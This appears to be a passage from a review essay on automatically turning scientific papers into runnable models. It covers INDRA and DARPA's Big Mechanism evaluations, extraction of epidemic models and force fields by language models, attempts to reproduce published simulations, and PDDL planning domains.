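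Vulcan's next system, AURA, let scientists do the encoding themselves after 20 hours of training. This reduced the need for logicians but did not save time. The most experienced biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page, and the resulting model answered 47% of the new biology questions. The chemist's model answered 73% of the practice questions but only 18% of the new ones. Gunning and colleagues attribute this partly to the chemist having tuned the model to the practice set. Someone who knows the answers in advance can easily build a formal model that gives them, and this problem also affects several of the later tests.

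AURA's designers considered having software read the textbooks but decided against it because they didn't expect any automatic method to capture enough detail to answer exam questions.

### From a sentence to a rate law

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later funded work on automatic reading through its Big Mechanism programme. Teams built software to read papers on cancer, combine the findings into models of how signals travel inside a cell, and use the models to explain what drugs do. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these systems in detail, the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler (INDRA).

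Take the sentence "MEK phosphorylates ERK". It means that one protein, MEK, attaches a phosphate group to another, ERK, which switches ERK on. INDRA turns it into equations in four steps:

1. Separate language-processing software parses the sentence and finds an event, phosphorylation, with MEK as the agent and ERK as the thing affected.
2. The same software grounds the names by linking each to a database entry. For the specific proteins MEK1 and ERK2, these are the entries for the genes MAP2K1 and MAPK1.
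3. INDRA fills in a template, which it calls a Statement. The template for phosphorylation has places for the enzyme, the substrate, the site on the substrate and the supporting text. If the sentence doesn't mention a site, that place stays blank.
4. An assembler turns the Statements into reaction rules, and the rules into differential equations.

The choices that the sentence leaves open all come up in the last step. The user makes them by selecting an assembly policy. Write E for the concentration of free MEK, S for ERK without the phosphate, P for ERK with it, and C for MEK and ERK while they are stuck together. Two of the policies give

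```
One-step:   E + S → E + P        dP/dt = k·E·S

Two-step:   E + S ⇌ C → E + P    dC/dt = kf·E·S − (kr + kc)·C
                                 dP/dt = kc·C
```

Under the one-step law, doubling the amount of ERK always doubles the rate. Under the two-step law it doesn't, because each MEK molecule is busy while it holds an ERK. If C settles quickly, setting dC/dt to zero gives C = E·S/Km, where Km = (kr + kc)/kf. Since every MEK molecule is either free or in a complex, the rate becomes

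```
dP/dt = kc·M·S / (Km + S)
```

where M is the total amount of MEK. This is the Michaelis–Menten law, and the rate can never exceed kc·M.

How much the choice of rate law matters depends on numbers that are also missing from the sentence. INDRA's default values are kf = 10⁶ per molar per second, kr = 0.1 per second and kc = 100 per second, which give a Km of about 100 micromolar. If the user picks k so that the two laws agree when ERK is very scarce, they differ by about 1% when ERK is at 1 micromolar. But if kc is only 0.1 per second, Km falls to 0.2 micromolar, and at the same ERK concentration the one-step law gives six times the rate given by the other law.

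INDRA offers four policies for phosphorylation:

| Policy | Rules | Free parameters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, simple | 1 | 1 | The limit on how fast the enzyme can work |
| One-step, Michaelis–Menten | 1 | 2 | The enzyme–substrate complex as a separate quantity |
| Two-step | 2 | 3 | ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate |
| ATP-dependent | 3 | 5 | Products that stay stuck to the enzyme |

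The most detailed policy isn't always the best, because each extra parameter has to be estimated from data. But some questions require the detail. For example, a model without ATP can't represent the many cancer drugs that work by taking ATP's place on the enzyme.

This is a much better way to handle underspecified text than picking one model without reporting the alternatives. The Statement records only what the source supports and the policy records what the user added, and anyone can rerun the assembly with another policy. But this only works for ambiguities that INDRA's developers anticipated. Under every policy, the rules also assume by default that any protein feature a sentence doesn't mention is irrelevant to the reaction.

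### Tests on purpose-written English

Gyori and colleagues first tried INDRA on p53, a protein that helps cells respond to DNA damage. According to a review by Purvis and Lahav, p53 activity pulses after a break in both strands of the DNA but stays high after a break in only one. Gyori's team wrote a short sentence for each arrow in the review's diagram, such as "Wip1 inactivates ATM", and INDRA turned the sentences into equations.

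Neither model behaved as the review described. The researchers fixed the single-strand model by adding sentences about how cells inactivate two of the other proteins. The double-strand model still didn't pulse until they also added that the protein ATM activates itself. So INDRA had translated the diagram faithfully, but the diagram lacked reactions that the pulses depend on. Purvis and Lahav's group knew about the inactivating reactions, which appear in its equations, and had probably omitted them to keep the diagram simple.

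In a more detailed version, the results depended on the wording. "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule" produced pulses. A biologist could easily write "ATM phosphorylates itself" and mean the same thing, but INDRA translated that sentence as each molecule modifying only itself, which produced no pulses with any of the parameter values the researchers tried.

The next test concerned vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that blocks a mutant protein, BRAF, which keeps ERK switched on in many melanomas. ERK activity drops after treatment but partly recovers while the drug is still present. The researchers first described the standard pathway in 14 sentences, which became 99 differential equations. This model reproduced the drop but not the recovery. Adding a feedback loop reactivated RAS, a protein further up the pathway, but not ERK. ERK recovered to about 30% of its maximum once the researchers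 also wrote that BRAF molecules can pair up and that the drug binds pairs less well. This version had 18 sentences and 353 equations.

Modelling the feedback loop required help from a person. INDRA's search of the pathway databases found that ERK phosphorylates a protein called SOS and that ERK inactivates it, but not that the phosphorylation causes the inactivation. To learn this, the researchers had to read a paper that one of the databases cited. They also specified that ERK can't act on SOS while bound to a third protein. Nobody knows whether that is true, but without this assumption the number of reactions would have increased enormously.

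In the last test, INDRA reproduced a map of the RAS signalling pathway that experts had drawn by hand, and the researchers corrected and extended the map by editing sentences.

These tests are good evidence that INDRA can turn simple English into the equations the English implies, and that running the equations exposes gaps in the prose. They are weak evidence about the biology, because the researchers kept adding sentences until the simulations showed behaviour they already knew about. The researchers also had not calibrated the melanoma models against data, and they say the superiority of the final version is "not rigorously proven".

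The tests are also weak evidence of how well the system reads real papers, because the researchers wrote the input themselves. Even on this input, the reading system correctly interpreted only eight of eleven rewordings of "Wip1 inactivates ATM". One of its three failures involved a spelling mistake and another a grammatical error.

### A thousand papers in a week

DARPA hired MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, to evaluate Big Mechanism. The final report, MITRE (2018), covers the reading, assembly and explanation phases.

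In the reading phase, each team's software had a week to process 1,000 full papers and return "index cards". Each card had to give two molecules, the interaction between them, their database identifiers and the supporting text. Four teams' systems finished in time and returned cards for between 71% and 90% of the papers. Biologists at MITRE then judged each team's cards for around ten papers. Precision, the share of judged cards that were correct, ranged from 0.23 to 0.63.

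These figures are generous because a card could pass with the wrong database identifiers. Among cards with the right names, 70% to 81% had both identifiers right, so even the best team got at most about half its cards completely right (0.63 × 0.81 ≈ 0.51). MITRE also excluded from the calculation cards that repeated another card or only reported background from earlier studies. For every team, fewer than half the submitted cards were unique claims about the paper's own experiments.

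When scientists edited the cards for 100 of the papers, every team's precision rose. Two teams reached about 0.95, but the team with the largest output improved only from 0.49 to 0.58.

A stricter check of INDRA found even lower accuracy. *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation* reports that Hoyt and colleagues (2019) checked 2,989 INDRA Statements by hand, counting a Statement as correct only if every detail was correct. They found that 30.7% were correct, 48.6% needed fixing and 20.7% couldn't be fixed. The most common error was misidentifying a name.

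The software in these tests predates today's language models, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurately machines read now. The kinds of mistake are more informative. In MITRE's second phase, none of the four systems grounded "ERK" correctly. Three linked it to EPHB2, a receptor protein that shares the abbreviation, and one didn't link it to anything. ERK names a protein family, and the standard databases had entries only for the family's members. A model built from the three systems' cards would be well-formed, but it would represent "MEK phosphorylates ERK" as MEK phosphorylating EPHB2.

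### When the human readers disagree

MITRE had planned to score the machines against a gold standard of human answers. Eight scientists with little training in this work made index cards for 37 of the papers. MITRE checked 40 of the cards, and 34 had the right molecules and interaction. With database identifiers included, only 3 were right. The scientists had left out many identifiers. Others came from the wrong database, perhaps because the instructions were unclear, or were for the wrong species, including gorillas, frogs, opossums and squirrels.

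Machines were much better than people at looking up identifiers. When the teams' software redid the identifiers on the scientists' 40 cards, at least one system got everything right on 29 of them, and the best single system did so on 26. The best division of labour was therefore for people to identify the interactions and for machines to look up the names.

The scientists also chose different findings to record. MITRE checked 35 interactions recorded from papers that more than one of them had read, and found that at least two people had noticed only 19 (54%). It concluded that producing a usable gold standard would take extensive training and a lot of time, so it had its own biologists judge the machines' cards against the quoted evidence instead.

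If a second competent reader finds only about half of what the first one wrote down, a score based on expert answers is hard to interpret on its own. Software that matches half of the first reader's list may be as good as a person, or it may be missing half of what matters. Judging each card against its evidence avoids this problem for precision, but it can't measure recall, the share of the paper's findings that the software found, because nobody has a complete list of those findings.

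MITRE reports that four machine systems together matched half of the scientists' corrected cards, about the rate at which another scientist would have matched them. The comparison favours the machines because it pools their results and because they were given the sentence each card came from, whereas a second scientist had to find it in the paper. The best single system fully matched 13 of the 40 cards.

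Some of the disagreement was about what to record, not what the papers meant, and clearer rules helped. For the second phase, three MITRE biologists searched ten papers only for experimental findings that a paper mentioned at least three times. They kept a finding if at least two of them had noted it independently and all three later agreed on it. All three had independently noted 56% of the findings on the final list. The list is a sound basis for scoring, but it covers only what the papers repeat, so it would omit a detail mentioned once, such as the temperature of an experiment, even if a model depended on that detail.

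### Assembling the claims

Software that reads a thousand papers produces many overlapping claims. In the second phase of MITRE's evaluation, each system could submit only ten findings per paper, in order of importance, and got no credit for duplicates. Of the 50 findings on the biologists' list, 29 were simple ones in which one protein binds to another or adds or removes a phosphate group. The two best systems found 22 and 19 of these. The other 21 findings were indirect or conditional, such as "A, when bound to B, phosphorylates C". One system found four of them and the other three found none.

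This is a serious weakness for world models, because a model that includes "A phosphorylates C" without the condition will predict the reaction in cells where it doesn't happen.

Combining claims from many papers is even harder. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran six reading systems on 567,507 articles, but had only the abstract for two-thirds of them. The extracted claims and entries from curated databases came to about 6.7 million raw Statements, which INDRA then reduced in stages.

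INDRA first removed hypotheses, such as sentences that start "we tested whether". It then corrected the grounding of ambiguous names. "ER", for example, can mean the oestrogen receptor, the endoplasmic reticulum or the emergency room, and some reading systems always assigned it the same meaning. INDRA also discarded the 38% of Statements containing a name with no database entry, along with those that weren't about human genes. About 2.9 million Statements were left, and merging exact duplicates reduced them to roughly 900,000.

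Many of the remaining Statements are partial duplicates. "MEK phosphorylates ERK" and "MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1 at threonine 185" may describe the same reaction, but the second specifies a member of each protein family and the site. INDRA marks the detailed Statement as a refinement of the general one. It marked 38% of Statements as refinements of at least one other. A modeller can then keep only the most detailed version to avoid including the same reaction several times.

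The most specific Statements often have the least support. "CREB is phosphorylated" has 2,268 mentions in the corpus, while "RPS6KA1 phosphorylates CREB1" has three. A specific claim is evidence for the general one, but not the other way round. Keeping only the most detailed Statements can therefore mean relying on the sentences a reader is most likely to have misread.

People who curate databases by hand run into the same difficulty. Pathway Commons, which combines many curated databases, contains at least eight versions of the reaction in which MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1. They differ on whether MAP2K1 must already be phosphorylated, how many sites it modifies, and whether ATP appears in the reaction. Some of these differences are only in detail, but others would change the equations.

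Merging and refinement work on compatible claims. If one paper reports that a protein activates a second protein and another paper reports that it inhibits that protein, INDRA has two separate Statements, each with its own evidence. Both may be right, in different kinds of cell, but deciding that requires the experimental conditions, which the reading systems rarely captured. In the first phase, MITRE asked systems to mark whether each finding corroborated, extended, specified or contradicted an existing model. Three systems could tell corroboration from extension, but MITRE didn't report how well any of them spotted contradictions.

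### How much to believe each statement

Since reading systems make many errors, Bachman and colleagues checked a sample of Statements by hand and used the results to fit models that give every Statement a belief score. The score estimates how likely it is that the software extracted the claim correctly. A high score means that the claim probably appears in at least one paper or database, not that it is true.

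The main evidence that an extraction is correct is repetition, especially by different readers. Suppose a reader gets 30% of sentences wrong at random. If it independently extracts the same Statement from three sentences, and the Statement is wrong only if all three readings are, the chance of error is 0.3³, or about 3%. But suppose the reader makes the same mistake every time for 5% of Statements, such as always reading "ER" as the oestrogen receptor. Then more repetition by that reader can't bring the overall error rate below 5%, but checking against a second reader that makes different mistakes can. Bachman and colleagues found that the readers' outputs overlapped surprisingly little, so agreement between them was informative when it occurred.

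Repetition can't help much with most of the corpus, however, because 63% of the unique Statements rest on a single sentence or database entry. Only 82 Statements have more than 1,000 mentions each, including "TP53 binds MDM2" with 2,494. The best-supported claims tend to be ones every specialist already knows, and a machine reader is most useful for the others.

Even so, machine reading adds a lot to the curated databases. The creators of Pathway Commons estimate that it covers only 1% to 3% of the literature. One database recorded that the protein RCHY1 tags another, TP73, with ubiquitin, but it cited a paper without identifying a passage. INDRA attached four supporting sentences from two later papers. Bachman and colleagues also used the corpus to find protein interactions missing from BioGRID, a widely used database, so that curators could check them. Another use was to suggest why cancer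 cells that depend on one gene often depend on a second. Both uses produce leads for a person to follow up, which is sensible because the extracted claims may well be wrong.

### Explaining twenty drug experiments

The last phase of MITRE's evaluation came closest to testing a world model. Korkut and colleagues had treated a melanoma cell line with various drugs and measured how the levels of many proteins changed. MITRE picked 20 large changes, such as a fall in the level of one phosphorylated protein after a drug blocked another protein. Six teams tried to explain these changes using models they had built from papers, databases and their own knowledge.

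An explanation had to be a chain of interactions leading from the drug's target to the protein that changed. Each link needed a source, and the chain had to agree with the direction of the change, basic biochemistry and the mutations in the cells. Each team had to use a single network for all 20 results. The MITRE biologists judged 19 of the top team's explanations plausible and 17 of the second team's. The other four teams got 13, 11, 11 and 4.

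The 17-point entry probably provides better evidence for automation than the 19-point entry. In the 19-point entry, people wrote part of the model, reviewed the machine-read interactions in depth and helped find the explanations. In the 17-point entry, software assembled the model and found the explanations, although people had curated the databases it drew on, written rules to filter out biochemical nonsense and measured the reading software's error rates. Machine reading supplied 18 of the 29 interactions in the 17-point entry's explanations, compared with 10 of 25 in the 19-point entry's.

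Because the teams knew the results, a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction. A large signalling network contains many routes between any two proteins, some that would raise the level of the second and some that would lower it. Someone who knows that the level fell can look for a route that lowers it. Having to use one network throughout makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. MITRE's report doesn't describe the simple control of mixing in some false results, with the direction of change reversed, to see how many of those the teams could explain.

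The 20 results weren't independent tests. Eight of them concern the same protein, S6, at one of two neighbouring sites. In two others, the drug blocks the protein AKT and the change to explain is a fall in phosphorylated AKT, so the explanation needs no chain of intermediate steps. MITRE had also dropped two results because the drugs act on too many targets. That was reasonable, but it made the set easier than a random sample of drug experiments.

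A follow-up round shows more directly the limits of judging explanations by their plausibility. MITRE asked teams to explain five patterns across several melanoma cell lines. In one pattern, the protein c-Jun rises in one line and falls in another after treatment. One team attributed this to a network that can settle into either of two stable states, and another to differences in which signalling pathways the two lines use. Both explanations may be reasonable, but only an experiment could show which is right, and MITRE recommends testing such hypotheses in the laboratory. It deliberately scored explanations instead of predictions because the programme was about explaining mechanisms, and a model can predict well without doing so. That is a fair reason, but someone who wants to know what a new drug will do also needs the prediction.

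### ASKE and ASKEM

Two later DARPA programmes covered more than cancer. Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE), which DARPA announced in 2018, aimed to recover the knowledge and assumptions inside existing scientific models, including their computer code, and to update the models as new papers and data came out. Its successor, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM), aimed to give experts tools for finding, combining, editing and running models. ASKEM funded MIRA, software that represents models with shared templates, grounds their variables and converts them between formats.

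Whoever wrote the code has already made the choices that a sentence leaves open, such as whether to use SI or SI/N, so success with code is only limited evidence that machines can translate the text of a paper.

The programmes' documented outcomes are mostly software and worked examples, many of them from epidemiology. These show that experts can use the tools, but not how well machine-assembled models predict the results of new experiments, or how often experts using the tools accept a mistranslation without noticing.

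## Reconstruction studies: recovering published models from their papers

Many papers already contain a formal model, and recovering it by machine should be much easier than formalizing a theory that never had equations. Recovery can still fail in three ways. The reader, human or machine, may misread the paper. The paper may omit information, such as the initial number of infected people in an epidemic model. Or it may contain an error, such as a plus sign where a minus belongs, so that even an accurate reading produces a wrong model. Better language models should reduce misreading, but they can't read values that were never printed, so it matters how common each problem is.

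### From a PDF to a set of templates

MIRA-DB is a database of epidemic models that software has extracted from papers. It builds on MIRA, the modelling software that ASKEM funded. Mohbe, Nanglo and colleagues (2026), in *Literature-based extraction of compartmental epidemiology models with MIRA*, describe how a paper becomes a database entry:

1. A program searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for epidemiology papers that mention SIR, SEIR or "compartmental" models (models that divide a population into groups). It downloads the full text where it can.
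2. Other software finds the equations. It either looks for equation tags in the publisher's XML file or processes the PDF with one of two conversion tools, Marker and MinerU. MinerU returns equations both as text and as images, which makes four methods in all.
3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, converts the equations into code for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.
4. The pipeline runs the code. If it crashes, the language model has to correct it.
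5. The language model grounds each variable in an ontology, so that "I" in one paper and "Inf" in another both count as infectious people.
6. An algorithm assembles the equations into MIRA's templates, each of which stands for one kind of process.

The assembly step looks for terms that cancel. In the SIR equations, −βSI/N in the first line cancels βSI/N in the second, so the algorithm treats them as one process that moves people from S to I. It pairs −γI with γI in the same way to get recovery. Any term without a partner becomes a process that creates or removes people, such as births or deaths. This can expose mistakes. If the recovery term in the second line had a plus sign by mistake, the two γI terms would no longer cancel, and the model would contain two processes that create people.

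The search found 1,953 papers, of which 1,075 had full text available, and the pipeline produced models for 559 of those (52%). This isn't a success rate, because some of the other 516 papers may mention an SIR model without printing one, and the 559 models were counted without being checked against their papers. Using the language model cost about a fifth of a cent per paper.

### How close the equations come

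To measure accuracy, Mohbe and colleagues built a gold standard of 12 models by hand and compared the automatic versions with it in three ways. Two of the measures use the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

- **Compartment Jaccard (CJ)** compares the lists of compartments. Software that found S and I but missed R would score 2/3.
- **Term-set Jaccard (TJ)** compares the terms on the right-hand sides of the equations.
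- **Tree-edit similarity (TES)** represents each equation as a tree of operations and measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other. Identical trees score 1.

The combined score is

```
0.2·CJ + 0.5·CJ·TJ + 0.3·CJ·TES
```

so a model with the wrong compartments can't earn much for its equations.

| Source of the equations | Compartments | Terms | Tree-edit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
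| PDF, through Marker | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PDF, through MinerU, as text | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Publisher's XML | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| PDF, through MinerU, as images | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

With Marker, six of the 12 models scored a perfect 1 and the worst scored 0.77. The XML average leaves out two papers for which that method produced no usable model, and counting them as zero would lower the average to 0.60. The same language model handled all four kinds of input, so the form in which it received the equations must explain much of the difference in scores. For example, MinerU's text output often garbles Greek letters and subscripts, which are common in epidemic models. Mohbe and colleagues haven't yet analysed the causes of failure systematically.

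The sample of twelve papers is small and probably easy. The papers came from BioModels, a repository whose staff encode published models by hand, so people had already extracted a model from each one.

The measures also penalize some serious mistakes too lightly. Before comparing terms, the software strips numerical coefficients, and SymPy stores a minus sign as a coefficient of −1. If the software strips those too, an SIR model with the wrong sign on recovery, so that recovering makes people infectious, gets full marks for both compartments and terms. Even if the tree comparison scored the faulty equation zero and averaged over all three equations, the combined score would be 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

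The largest gap is that MIRA-DB extracts the symbols β and γ but not their values. Without the values, nobody can tell whether the model predicts an epidemic, since that depends on whether β is larger than γ. For extracting values, Mohbe and colleagues point to *Variable Extraction for Model Recovery in Scientific Literature* (Liu, Noriega and colleagues, 2024), in which people marked 847 variable values and 1,236 descriptions in 22 papers on pandemics. The best automatic method reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.53 or 0.64, depending on how strict the scoring was. Today's language models would probably do much better, but part of the difficulty is that a parameter often has several values in one paper. In one of the marked passages, α = 20 belongs to a scenario in which less than 20% of people catch the disease, compared with about 90% in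 the baseline, so the scenario has to be extracted along with the value to reproduce the right epidemic.

### Copying numbers: molecular force fields

A study from October 2026 tests the recovery of numbers directly. A force field is the set of formulas and values that a molecular simulation uses to work out how molecules attract and repel one another. One of the standard formulas is the Lennard-Jones potential, which gives the energy of two sites at a distance r:

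```
u(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6]
```

Here σ sets the size of the sites and ε sets the strength of the attraction. The formulas are standard, so the work is finding the values and assigning each to the right site on the molecule. A file for chlorine needs 15 values, and one for acetone needs 48.

In *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* (2026), Fleckenstein, Rodin and colleagues extracted 114 force fields from 21 publications. Their software converts each PDF to text, removes references and footers, and finds the tables. A language model then fills in the machine-readable file. They ran five language models three times each and compared the results with files prepared by hand. Each language model had 8,166 values to find over its three runs.

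| Language model | Accuracy (average over papers) | Wrong values | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 231 | 76 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92.3% | 310 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.9% | 420 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 336 | 662 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 401 | 2,151 |

Of the 4,632 errors, 63% were missing values, 14% were wrong coordinates, 10% were other wrong numbers and 9% were miscounts, such as the wrong number of sites. The rest were mostly misread electrical properties. These totals are a bit misleading, because GPT-4o accounts for nearly three-quarters of the missing values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better model, had 96% fewer missing values than GPT-4o but only 42% fewer wrong ones. Wrong values are also more dangerous, because they are usually harder to spot than missing ones.

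A simulation needs every value to be right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got them all right in 71% of the files. With about 24 values per file and 96% of all values correct, evenly spread errors would leave only about 40% of files perfect, so the errors must cluster in particular models or papers. All five language models scored between roughly 75% and 81% on one 2017 paper, which suggests that the paper itself was hard to use. Fleckenstein and colleagues explain that papers can be hard to use because authors scatter the data across text, tables and figures, or give distances and angles where the file needs coordinates. Some give no coordinates at all, so the reader has to compute the molecule's resting shape.

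The test has two limitations. One paper from 1994 supplied 62 of the 114 force fields, although excluding it changes the accuracies only slightly and does not change the ranking. More seriously, the papers and reference files are all public, so the language models may have been trained on the answers, and recalling those answers would not help with a new paper.

### RESCORE: matching a published figure

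Recovering equations and values separately doesn't guarantee a working simulation. Bhat, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RESCORE*, therefore set a harder task in control engineering, the field that designs systems such as cruise control. Their software had to write a program that reproduces a simulation figure from a paper. They report reconstructing simulations for 40.7% of evaluated papers, and they conclude that only 44.2% of 500 recent conference papers specified their parameters well enough. The two percentages have different denominators:

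| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| The 100 most-cited papers from each of five years of one conference | 500 |
| A language model judged the simulation recoverable | 271 |
| A human expert agreed (the 44.2%) | 221 |
| The material fitted into the language model's input | 194 |
| The software judged that its figure matched the published one (the 40.7%) | 79 |
| Two experts gave the figure a good score on average | 62 |

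The actual figure is 79 out of 500, or 16%. Multiplying the percentages gives 18% because it ignores the 27 papers that dropped out between the two stages. By the experts' judgement, the figure is 12%.

The 44.2% pass rate depends on more than whether a paper's parameters were complete. To pass, a paper also had to contain its own simulations and a clear target figure, and it couldn't involve training a neural network. The 120 papers that the language model rejected included 25 that trained neural networks and 19 with no simulation figure. Bhat and colleagues also left out another 109 papers on which the model returned no verdict, many of which had ambiguous parameters. The true share with complete parameters is therefore probably higher than 44.2%, but nobody has measured it. A purely theoretical paper has no simulation to recover, so it shouldn't count as a failed reconstruction. For papers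 that do have one, the success rate by the experts' standard is probably between 12% and 32% (62 of 194).

An expert also spent about 20 minutes on each of the 194 papers, marking the important equations and listing the parameter values. One agent then transcribed the equations, a second wrote the program, and a third compared its plot with the published one and suggested corrections, for up to eight rounds. The screening had removed papers with obvious gaps, so the software probably caused most of the remaining failures. The most common failure was replacing a difficult optimisation problem with an easier one, which better language models should be able to fix.

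Comparing plots raised the share of papers with a good score from 21% to 32%. For a paper on cruise control, the first program mixed up two safety boundaries with almost identical slopes (0.600 and 0.599) but different intercepts. The program ran normally, and the mistake was visible only in the plot.

But the published figure was both the guide and the test, which makes success easier, much as tuning to the practice questions helped Project Halo's chemist. A program can also match the figure better without following the paper's text much more closely. According to the language models that graded the code, the share of the paper's equations it contained rose only from 73% to 74%.

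In *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling*, Tewari and Kimko (2026) asked a team of agents to rebuild a published four-equation model of how rats absorb the drug atenolol, and to run it with the published parameters. When they switched off the agents' task list, the agents lost the instruction to use the published parameters and fitted them to the data instead. The average R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.77, even though the model was less faithful to the original. Every version of the system with a component removed had a higher R² than the full system, including one that couldn't consult the paper and overestimated the peak drug level by 24%.

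### How often people succeed

Human attempts to reproduce models suggest how much any reader could recover from a paper. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 455 published models of biological processes, all systems of ordinary differential equations. Curators at BioModels encoded each model, or checked the authors' file if there was one, and ran it in different software from the original. A model passed if it reproduced at least one of the paper's main figures. The process took about a week per model.

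| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the paper | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after the curators corrected it | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Never reproduced | 169 | 37% |

The curators identified a cause for 99 of the 169 failures. Of these 99 papers, 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked initial conditions and 36 had inconsistent equations, with some overlap. In total, 75 lacked a parameter value or an initial condition, and the only problem in the other 24 was inconsistent equations. The curators never found the cause of the remaining 70 failures.

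Software that turned all 455 papers into running models, using only the papers, would have had to make up numbers for at least 75 of them. A very high success rate at producing models that run may therefore be a sign that the software is making up missing numbers.

Misreading probably explains few of the human failures. The curators did this work full time and consulted one another about difficult cases. Stronger evidence comes from the 66 models whose authors supplied a machine-readable file. Nobody had to transcribe these models, but 29 of them (44%) still didn't reproduce directly.

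Curators tended to leave out models that looked hopeless at first glance, so Tiwari and colleagues think their audit underestimated the problem. Other audits give much worse figures. *JSim, an open-source modeling system for data analysis* (2013) reports that all but five of about 1,000 curated models in two repositories needed corrections to errors in the publications. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* cites a claim that over 95% of more than 1,200 models were irreproducible, but the source is a personal communication. The figures probably differ largely because some audits were stricter than others. A paper with a harmless typo needs correction, but its model may still reproduce a published figure. Tiwari and colleagues' audit is the best guide of the three because they state their criteria and list every model.

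*From FAIR to CURE*, a set of guidelines from 2026, suggests that reproducibility in systems biology could be called solved, thanks to standard file formats and software. That may be true for researchers who use these tools well, but it doesn't help with the decades of earlier papers, which are mostly what a machine reader would be reading. Standard files also need checking. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (2025) covers the simulation files for 1,055 curated models and reports at least one minor mistake in almost all the existing files.

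### When the information isn't there

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF that isolates the effect of missing information. An agent built a simulation of water pushing oil out of an underground reservoir, then wrote three descriptions of it: detailed instructions, a technical report and a short paragraph in the style of a journal article. Three new agents each rebuilt the simulation from a different description.

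All three simulations ran and passed the simulator's built-in checks on the conservation of mass. The one built from the detailed instructions was very close to the original. The technical report didn't specify how the fluids' density changes with pressure, because the first agent had never decided this and had used the simulator's default, in which the fluids are compressible. The agent working from the report assumed that they weren't, so the water sank quickly beneath the oil instead of mixing with it. The agent with the journal-style paragraph also moved some of the wells and gave the reservoir a different shape, which changed how much fluid it held.

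A better language model couldn't have supplied the right density law either, but it could have flagged the gap and either asked or listed the alternatives, as INDRA's assembly policies do. It could also have looked elsewhere for the missing information. Tewari and Kimko's agents search for the authors' code before they try to transcribe equations, and BioModels curators sometimes read a missing initial value off the left edge of a plot. Asking the authors works less often. Tiwari and colleagues tried to contact authors about 90 models and received replies about 27.

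### When the paper is wrong

The journal-style paragraph in the SINTEF experiment also wrongly described the fluids as having constant densities. The agent that assumed incompressible fluids followed the text faithfully and ended up further from the original simulation as a result.

Mistakes like this are common in real papers. The errors that BioModels curators could correct included wrong signs, missing terms, 0.01 printed as 0.001 or the reverse, and micromoles instead of nanomoles. Language models can catch some of these because many errors violate a constraint that the equations should satisfy. In the SIR model, nobody enters or leaves the population, so the three right-hand sides must add up to zero. With the wrong sign on recovery in the second equation, they add up to 2γI.

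Whether a language model runs such a check seems to depend on whether it is told to. Tewari and Kimko tell their agents to add up the drug absorbed over time and compare it with the dose. They explain in the instructions that even the best language models reliably catch errors when told to cross-check, but miss them when told only to implement the equations. They don't give a measured rate for this, but *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports the same pattern in medicine, where language models found errors when told to act as auditors and otherwise tended to copy them, including an invalid clinical trial number. The language model's ability also matters. On an antibody model with 93 equations, one of the cheaper language models resolved a mass-balance problem in two of three attempts.

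Other errors break no rules. If a paper gives β as 0.03 instead of 0.3, the equations still balance, but R0 is 0.3 and the model produces no epidemic. A reader would notice the mistake if the paper also had a figure showing 300 people ill at the peak. Without the figure, even a skilled reader could not detect it, because 0.03 is a possible value for some other disease.

Correcting an error also means departing from the text. The authors presumably ran the model with β = 0.3, but they published a different value. A translator that changes values until the curves match will sometimes change one that was right. The safest practice is to record the printed value, the corrected value and the reason for the change, so that an expert can reverse it.

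## Benchmarks: running the generated model and checking its predictions

Scores that measure how closely a generated model resembles a published one barely penalise a wrong sign, and they can mark down equations that look different but behave identically. The tests below instead run the generated model. A language model writes it from a description, or only from what it learned in training, and researchers compare the generated model's behaviour with a trusted reference, such as a correct simulator or a set of laboratory results.

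### Planning domains

The simplest tests come from automated planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a world as a list of facts, each true or false, and a list of actions that change them. This action lets a laboratory robot load a tube into a centrifuge that holds one tube:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?t - tube ?c - centrifuge)
  :precondition (and (holding ?t) (lid-open ?c) (empty ?c))
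  :effect       (and (in ?t ?c)
                     (not (holding ?t))
                     (not (empty ?c))))
```

The robot can load the tube only if all three preconditions are true: it is holding the tube, the lid is open and the centrifuge is empty. Afterwards the tube is in the centrifuge, the robot's hand is free and the centrifuge is no longer empty. Software called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a given goal.

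Small omissions cause serious errors here. Without the lid precondition, the shortest plan has the robot push the tube against a closed lid, because opening the lid would add a step. Without the last effect, the centrifuge always stays "empty", so the robot can load any number of tubes. Both files are still well-formed, and a planner will accept them.

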